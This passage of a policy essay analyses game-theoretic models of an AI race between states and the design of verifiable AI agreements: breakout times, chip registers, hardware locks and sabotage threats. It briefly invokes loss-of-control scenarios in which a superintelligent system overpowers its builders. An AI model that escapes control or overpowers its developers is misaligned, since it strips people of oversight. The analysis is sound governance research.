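where q is its chance of losing when both follow the same policy. For two equal states with σ at 0.1, the right side is (W/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 2.59W − 1. In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), the state pauses only if C is at least 1.59. If W falls to 0.7, a C of 0.81 is enough.

Suppose a state puts C at 1.2. When W is 1, pausing is worth 0.50 to it and racing about 0.55, so it races. When W is 0.7, a state that loses without a catastrophe keeps 0.3. Pausing is then worth 0.65 and racing 0.60, so the state pauses. It views the catastrophe the same way in both cases and changes its policy only because losing is less bad.

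A state needs a much stronger reason to pause when its rival is racing. For equal states, C must reach 8.86 when W is 1, or 5.91 when W is 0.7. Combining these thresholds gives the four outcomes that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony.

| | Preemption: both race | Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to | Subversion: only the leader pauses | Safe Harmony: both pause |
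|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | – | Above 8.86 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | – | Above 5.91 |
| Leader wins 88% of even races, W = 1 | C below 1.35 | – | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

In the last row, a lagging state raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. The leader may accept this because it still wins 62 per cent of the time, and safely. A state can therefore rationally keep to a pause that its rival is breaking, but only if it has a large lead and fears catastrophe more than defeat.

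In the model by Roussel and colleagues, somebody builds superintelligence even if both states pause, so the word "pause" is misleading. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula has no outcome in which nobody succeeds. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for equal states from 1.59 to 0.76, but only because speed then has less effect on who wins. A real moratorium might leave neither state with superintelligence. A government might like that outcome more than the model implies if it mostly fears losing, but would like it less if it mostly wants to win.

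Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the safety institutes that followed it. These are good evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government fears a catastrophe more than defeat. The Trump administration's 2025 plan to dismantle barriers to AI development suggests that the administration fears defeat more.

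### Why a decisive prize may not be worth racing for

People who favor a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman derive the dangers of a race from the same assumptions.

A rival that expected to lose its independence would have reason to attack the leading project before it was finished. It might hold back if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The leader might try to hide its work, but the huge data centres it needs are hard to conceal. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If the rival can steal the leader's research by spying, the leader is paying for both programmes, and if it can't, the rival has more reason to use force.

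The danger of losing control also grows with the advantage that winning the race would bring. An AI can overwhelm every other country's armed forces and AI systems only if it improves faster than they can respond, which leaves its developers little time to make it safe. A system that can defeat a superpower could also defeat the state that built it. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

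Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back alone. If the rival holds back with probability π, the expected payoff is 10π from holding back and 2π + (1 − π) from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever π is above about 11 per cent.

That low figure depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would have to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would also show restraint. The two sides' ranking of the outcomes makes the game a trust dilemma, but how much trust they need depends on the size of the payoffs.

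They also give an example in which a frightened state races anyway. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building is therefore the smaller risk, even though it endangers everyone. The United States would do better to hold back if an agreement could cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

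Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who expect a decisive lead. If James Fearon is right that nuclear retaliation would still deter an attack, a state would gain less by winning the race, and its rivals would have less reason to start a war over it. States might then race for ordinary commercial and military advantages, and Katzke and Futerman don't claim that such a race would be self-defeating.

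### Once a race has begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger may not slow a race that is already under way. Suppose that AGI will be safe with probability π and second place is worth nothing. The first state to deploy AGI expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, where V is the value of winning, D the damage from a disaster and I the cost of the investment. The second state expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and going first is better whenever πV exceeds I.

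Suppose V is 10, D is 100, I is 1 and the chance of safety is 50 per cent. The first state then expects a payoff of −46 and the second expects −50. Both expect large losses, but each state would still rather go first.

The shared cost cancels in the same way in the model by Abraham and colleagues when the other country is already accelerating. It doesn't cancel in the model by Roussel and colleagues, because a state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely. Tan's result therefore depends on the assumption that a state can't reduce the danger by being careful on its own. He also compares going first with going second, but not with both states stopping. His argument explains why neither would stop alone, but it doesn't rule out an agreement to stop together.

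*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the fastest possible pace of AI development. A disaster can happen only when the most capable AI has moved ahead of safety knowledge. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and fall at a rate β as its rival's AI improves.

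If the risk of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace. If it is between that and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing isn't stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint becomes easier because companies give up less progress by waiting for safety knowledge to catch up.

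When companies can hide their progress for a time, the middle range becomes less favourable to restraint, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The cooperative strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe is also harder to apply to states, because a leader that slows down lets its follower catch up. A company might accept that to protect its profits, but a government that thinks its survival depends on a lead probably would not.

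### Where the four models agree

| Model | Winner's prize | Loser's fate | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 1 − e, never worse than a disaster | Grows as the winner cuts safety |
| Abraham and colleagues | A | B, which is positive | A cost c if either country accelerates |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 − W, never below 0 | A 15% chance of −C if a racing state wins |
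| Katzke and Futerman | A decisive military advantage | At the winner's mercy | War, loss of control and tyranny at home |

In all four models, the competitors do better on average if everyone is careful than if everyone hurries, even where each has good reason to hurry. The pressure to race also weakens in all four as the difference between winning and losing shrinks, whether through less hostility, a better result for the loser, or a lead that isn't decisive.

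The models differ on whether a greater danger encourages restraint. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, it does if the danger is large enough compared with the prize. Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of a disaster at 0, so their model can't show the effect of a worse one. Only Katzke and Futerman make the danger grow with the prize, which is why they are the most optimistic about cooperation between states that expect a decisive lead.

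*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers some further support for the importance of the prize, although its model concerns companies. In the model, three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

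Gan attributes the difference to the laboratories' competition for a commercial prize and to the fact that each bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders in which he removes the causes. The percentages are illustrative because his inputs describe a scenario. He also finds that one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord that requires safety audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so it would not slow the race in Gan's model.

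### When only one side fears a disaster

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of the danger. In the earlier example, where accelerating alone is worth 2, suppose that one government puts the shared cost at 3 and the other at 1. The less worried government will accelerate whatever its rival does. The more worried one would have preferred mutual restraint, but it anticipates this and accelerates too, because it expects a payoff of 3 from racing and 1 from holding back. A single government that believes, even wrongly, that AI is controllable can therefore turn a trust dilemma into a race.

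Such disagreement is likely. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. Researchers are also divided, with 40 per cent in the 2023 survey seeing at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043.

Making both governments afraid of an AI disaster may not slow the race, because each might trust its own engineers more than its rival's. Tan shows that this belief adds D × (π₁ − π₂) to the value of going first, where D is the damage from a disaster, π₁ is the chance that a state's own AI will be safe, and π₂ is the chance that its rival's will be. If a state puts these chances at 90 and 70 per cent, the belief adds 4 if the state puts D at 20, and 20 if it puts D at 100. A campaign that persuaded Washington that Chinese AI was dangerous, but not that American AI was, could therefore speed up the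 race.

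## Can an AI agreement expose cheating before it pays?

A government that prefers restraint to racing still has to find out in time if its rival has broken the agreement. Let D be the time it takes to detect a violation, L the time it takes to respond, and B the breakout time, after which nobody can undo the cheater's advantage. A state can safely keep the agreement if

D + L < B.

Scientists took more than five years to detect the illegal production of CFC-11, but the damage built up so slowly that the parties could still prevent most of it. Cheating on an AI agreement might produce a decisive advantage within months or weeks. The other parties would have to detect the cheating and respond effectively within that time, and it takes time to restart a research programme, cut off a cheater's supply of chips or disable its data centre.

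A treaty can change all three terms. Inspections shorten D, penalties agreed in advance shorten L, and B grows if states have fewer chips to misuse. (Fearon's war constraint applies a similar test to weapons, since it depends on whether a state would benefit from a rapid buildup from the agreed level.) A treaty can also make victory less valuable, which gives a state less reason to cheat even when it might succeed.

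### How long a secret training run takes

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Ten thousand such chips would do 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so they would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years |
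| 81,000 (the Horinger site in China) | 36 days | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2 in Tennessee) | 2.6 days | 26 days |

Developers publish little about how much computation their newest models took, so the last column assumes that the largest run of 2026 uses 10²⁷ operations. If the real figure is different, the times change in proportion. The sizes of the two named sites come from Cottier and Bye's estimates.

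Better algorithms shorten all these times. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, the 29-day run will take about 10 days next year and 3 days the year after. A new invention could also shorten the run without warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another invention that good would cut the 29-day run to about 4 days.

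Training time is only part of B. The cheater must also collect the chips beforehand and turn the finished model into a military or economic advantage afterwards, which could take much longer than the training. But the cheater might be able to do most of the preparation lawfully, so inspectors might see nothing wrong until the training run began.

### How likely exposure has to be

An agreement can deter cheating without catching every cheater. Suppose that a state exposed in time ends up with P, the payoff when both sides cheat, because its rival starts racing too. If nobody exposes it in time, it gets T. Cheating is then no better than complying, which is worth R, if the chance of timely exposure is at least

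(T − R)/(T − P).

This is the same fraction that set how much the future had to count in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, gives an example in which T is 3.2, R is 2.5 and P is 1, so a 32 per cent chance of exposure is enough. If a decisive lead raised T to 10, the chance would have to be 83 per cent.

The potential victim may want more monitoring than deterrence requires. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time, and the formula leaves out S, the victim's payoff when that happens. In Gan's example, cutting the cheater's chance of success to 5 per cent would take about eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does and cost more than four times what either country gains from cooperating.

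Gan also shows why an agreement can become less safe while everyone obeys it. In his scenario, a leading country and a follower both stop improving their AI but go on adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The follower is six months behind, but if it cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to overtake the leader. It needs more than six because it has been learning from the leader, and there is less left to learn as it catches up. If it began cheating a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore catch cheating in time at the start of the pause, but no longer do so a year later.

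Shorter windows require more inspection, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries can't sustain an agreement at all. These dates aren't forecasts, because the payoffs are invented and he treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the original leader would still reach the most advanced AI first in his scenario. But any pause that limits training but not chip production has the same weakness.

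### A treaty that counts chips

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, deal with this in their draft by letting its governing council cap annual chip production. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and a technical body would carry out its decisions.

Besides banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft would ban further training of existing models beyond 10²³. The lower limit is meant to stop people from substantially improving the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. A developer planning a run above 10²² would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent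 in writing before the run began.

The rules for chips are even stricter. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site. It would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to verify it. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

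The table combines the drafters' view of how easily authorities could find a hidden cluster with the speeds assumed above.

| Hidden chips | Could authorities find them? | Time to break the 10²⁴ limit | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100 | Finding smaller ones may be quite difficult | 290 days | 79 years |

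A cluster of 1,000 chips, small enough to escape notice, could break the limit but would take years to produce a frontier model. This delay offers protection only as long as algorithms stay the same. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the hidden chips could do in about 11 months what would once have taken them nearly eight years.

Scher and his colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. They would offer asylum to whistleblowers. But a few people with ordinary computers could carry on some of this research, and satellites would not detect them. The research ban is probably both the hardest part of the treaty to verify and the part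 on which the rest depends.

The drafters also try to shorten L. A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then ordered an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The whole process might take little more than a week, fast enough to interrupt a 29-day run.

But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to cheat, could each veto inspections of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by encouraging both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies, and it permits "Protective Actions" against a violator, which range from cyberattacks to air strikes. A veto would also arouse suspicion.

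Letting states keep their chips also shortens B. Scher and his colleagues accept that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. The drafters mention but did not adopt a stronger safeguard, in which each side installs switches that let the other permanently shut down its chips.

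Governments could not start using these verification methods immediately. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), many of the methods need substantial time for testing, and new ways to train a model across scattered sites could make verification much harder. Governments that start this work only after an AI catastrophe may not have enough time for that testing.

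### Rules built into the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes moving some of the inspector's job into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitors its work. In the simpler version, this processor produces reports that other countries can trust, and governments deal with violations themselves. In the stricter version, it blocks forbidden computations. The major states would each hold a cryptographic key, and the chip would accept new rules only if all of them, or a large majority, had signed.

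Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build a monitoring processor for the chip, which would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand and a cheat had added 1,000 altered chips, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one altered chip. With 100 altered chips, the chance would be about 10 per cent, though so few chips would be less useful for training.

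Aarne and Petrie think that a rule a state can't break is probably less safe, in most cases, than one it only promises to keep. If the chips only report, a state that detects cheating can drop its own restraint immediately. But if locks on the chips enforce the rules, a cheater that has secretly learned to defeat them can race while its rival's chips are still locked. The locks increase B, because a cheater has to defeat them first, but they may also increase L.

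To compare the two versions, they use a simple model in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Cheating pays if

V × (1 − d) × x > 1,

where V is the value of winning a race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and x is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The table shows how high x must be before cheating pays.

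| Value of winning (V) | If d is 10% | If d is one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | Cheating never pays |
| 2 | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 37% | 50% |
| 5 | 22% | 30% |

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for V and 10 per cent a reasonable minimum for d, and conclude that fast detection could keep x below 74 per cent. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to V. In an open race between equals, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so even instant detection couldn't make the agreement hold where the table gives a figure below 50 per cent. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance might well put V at 3 or more.

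Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a breach that could bring a decisive advantage before anyone reacted. If governments thought such a breach possible, an agreement that relied on reports alone would be unstable, and built-in rules would be better. But if chips reported almost continuously, a cheater would have only hours, and Aarne and Petrie don't find it plausible at present that anyone could gain a decisive advantage that quickly. Even in the earlier invented example where the leader's AI doubled in capability every month, a few hours would have improved it by less than 1 per cent. Built-in rules also carry a risk in this case, because a hidden flaw in the locks would do the most damage when a short lead was decisive.

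### Warning instead of limits

A less ambitious agreement would let both countries keep building larger models as long as neither surprised the other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks, describes such an agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare any training run above a set size before it started and allow monitoring while it ran. Data centres would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint technical office would compare these records with lists of each country's chips and ask to visit a site if the two didn't match. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is much looser, since it obliges neither to report a training run.

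Daley thinks this bargain could appeal to both sides if they expect AI development to continue, if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, and if an emergency reaction to a surprise would harm them more than secrecy would help. His scheme therefore works best where Lipson's problem is least severe. He admits that a leader that expected a durable and decisive advantage would have no incentive to join, because giving warning would help its rival catch up.

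A warning is also worth less to the side with fewer chips. In the first table, Colossus 2 finishes a run of 10²⁶ operations in under three days. If China learned of that run on the first day and started one of the same size at Horinger, it would finish about 33 days after the Americans. China might combine several sites or rent chips abroad, but a warning alone can't make up for a large gap in computing power.

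Daley also points out that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, their warning comes too late. He wants the chips to report during training and the parties to agree beforehand on penalties for cheating, such as tighter inspection or lost access to markets.

### What inspectors would learn

States may refuse inspection even when it would catch cheats. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military forms are hard to tell apart and both are spreading through the economy and the armed forces. To establish what a system is for, inspectors might have to examine its algorithms, training data and planned uses. A rival could exploit that knowledge in business or war. Nuclear inspectors learn much less, because nuclear plants are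 specialised and reveal little about a country's conventional forces.

A limit on training avoids part of this problem. If no one may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, inspectors have to measure the training run but don't have to decide whether it is civilian or military. Daley notes that a large training cluster is easier to observe than a biological laboratory because it needs a lot of power, cooling and specialised chips. In a laboratory, the same tank might produce beer, vaccines or weapons.

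The inspectors would still learn secrets. Records of chip use could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or when a company is about to finish a model. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably insist on this, but they would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can check exactly what information leaves the site. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that the approach would work against a determined state. Better AI might let analysts extract more secrets from the same records. The inspected country would then release less, its rival would be less sure that the country was complying, and opponents of the agreement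 would demand more access.

Scientific evidence can't determine how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure followed from what seismologists could detect. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

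Instead of trying to limit AI itself, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware or adding a digital watermark. They point out that governments have created such differences before. American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets once stood on similar launch sites, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets still stood in the open. Making military AI recognisable might make it easier to limit particular weapons, but it would do little about a secret general-purpose model. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so their proposal isn't designed for a world in which one state gets decisively ahead.

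### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the US National Institute for Public Policy, oppose any AI treaty with China. They argue that China wants one because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would enforce the rules on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. They add that China, which is behind, would also gain from a treaty that slowed everyone down.

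They consider verification almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief or plan an email scam, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms treaties as precedents. They argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and expertise.

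The difference between the two legal systems is a serious problem for the other designs. An American engineer who reported a secret project could go to a newspaper or a court, but a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk, even with a promise of asylum. Scher and his colleagues expect each country to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they want to locate all the large clusters rather than rely on Chinese goodwill or voluntary declarations. The legal brief and email scam example is about using a finished model. Training a new one takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. This reply is weaker than it was a few years ago, because developers can now also improve a model's results by giving it more computation when it answers.

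The Versailles example concerns L rather than D. Better inspection would not have helped because, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, the other powers knew Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to act.

Their own policy needs some of the same monitoring. They describe how restricted Nvidia chips apparently reached unauthorised buyers through a scheme in Singapore, and how at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Governments that can't track chips well enough for a treaty will also struggle to deny them to China, and without a treaty no inspector could enter a Chinese data centre. But denial doesn't require Americans to stop their own work, so the United States loses less if China evades it. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of the key technologies will lose half its effect in five to ten years.

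An agreement could hold even if China intends to cheat whenever it expects to gain, as long as exposure is likely enough. If Chinese leaders would cheat even when they expected to lose by it, no inspection system would be enough. The historical cases can't show which would be true of China in an AI agreement.

### Threatening sabotage

A state could also try to stop a rival's project by threatening to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would warn the others that it was ready to sabotage a project that threatened its survival, first covertly and then, if necessary, openly. The paper recommends that the powers spell out these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also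 recommends mutual observation, similar to the unarmed surveillance flights under the Open Skies Treaty.

Sabotage is a kind of response, so it has to meet the same test as a treaty. The attacker must learn of the project, decide to act and do enough damage before B runs out. It might need to prepare access to the rival's computers years in advance. Even a successful attack may only delay the project, and the attacker would then have to repeat it against a rival with better defences.

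*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out other conditions for this kind of deterrence. States need clear red lines that they can monitor, and each must believe that the others are able and willing to enforce them. AI projects must be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. But companies have good commercial reasons to keep those governments out too. Governments may also be too slow to develop the necessary methods, and their leaders might not dare to use them.

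In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that preventive attacks on AI could lead to a major war. An attacker might choose covert sabotage to avoid this, but the victim could then struggle to identify the attacker, making it hard to deter the next attack by threatening to retaliate. A threat to sabotage the attacker's AI in return might not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race would welcome damage to both programmes.

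False alarms make the threat of sabotage more dangerous. In an invented example, a rival has a 2 per cent chance of cheating each year. Intelligence agencies would detect 90 per cent of real violations, but would also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when the rival was honest. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would then be real. If an inspection could independently confirm 90 per cent of the real alarms and dismiss 90 per cent of the false ones, 77 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be real. That is a strong reason to inspect before attacking, but inspection takes time, and a government that thought it had only three days might not wait. Sabotage is therefore safer as the last step in an agreement with good inspections than as a substitute for such an agreement.

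### Making victory worth less

If the parties can't make D + L shorter than B, they can still try to reduce what the winner gains. Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to do this. States could share access to their leading models, develop the most advanced AI in a joint project, or give each bloc a veto over the other's largest training runs. A state could run a shared model privately on its own chips, while the hardware prevented the state from copying the model or removing its safeguards. The developer could not withdraw access later.

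In the table above, two equal states can't sustain an agreement if winning is worth 3 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, because either gains by cheating at any x above 37 per cent. If sharing reduced the value of winning to 2, that threshold would rise to 56 per cent, and fast enough detection could sustain the agreement. But access protects a rival only if the other state has granted it before the crisis and can't take it back, because a state willing to break a limit on training will also break a promise to share what it trains.

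The leading state has an obvious reason to refuse shared access, which would give away its advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect it to prefer a narrower promise not to build anything that would threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents. A rival could check some of this, such as whether the leader was building a large missile defence. But to be sure the leader wasn't inventing an unfamiliar weapon, the rival might have to monitor its entire research system. The rival would also fall further behind economically while the promise held, and would have less to bargain with if the leader later broke it. It therefore has good reason to demand shared access early, while its military and economic strength still gives the leader a reason to agree.
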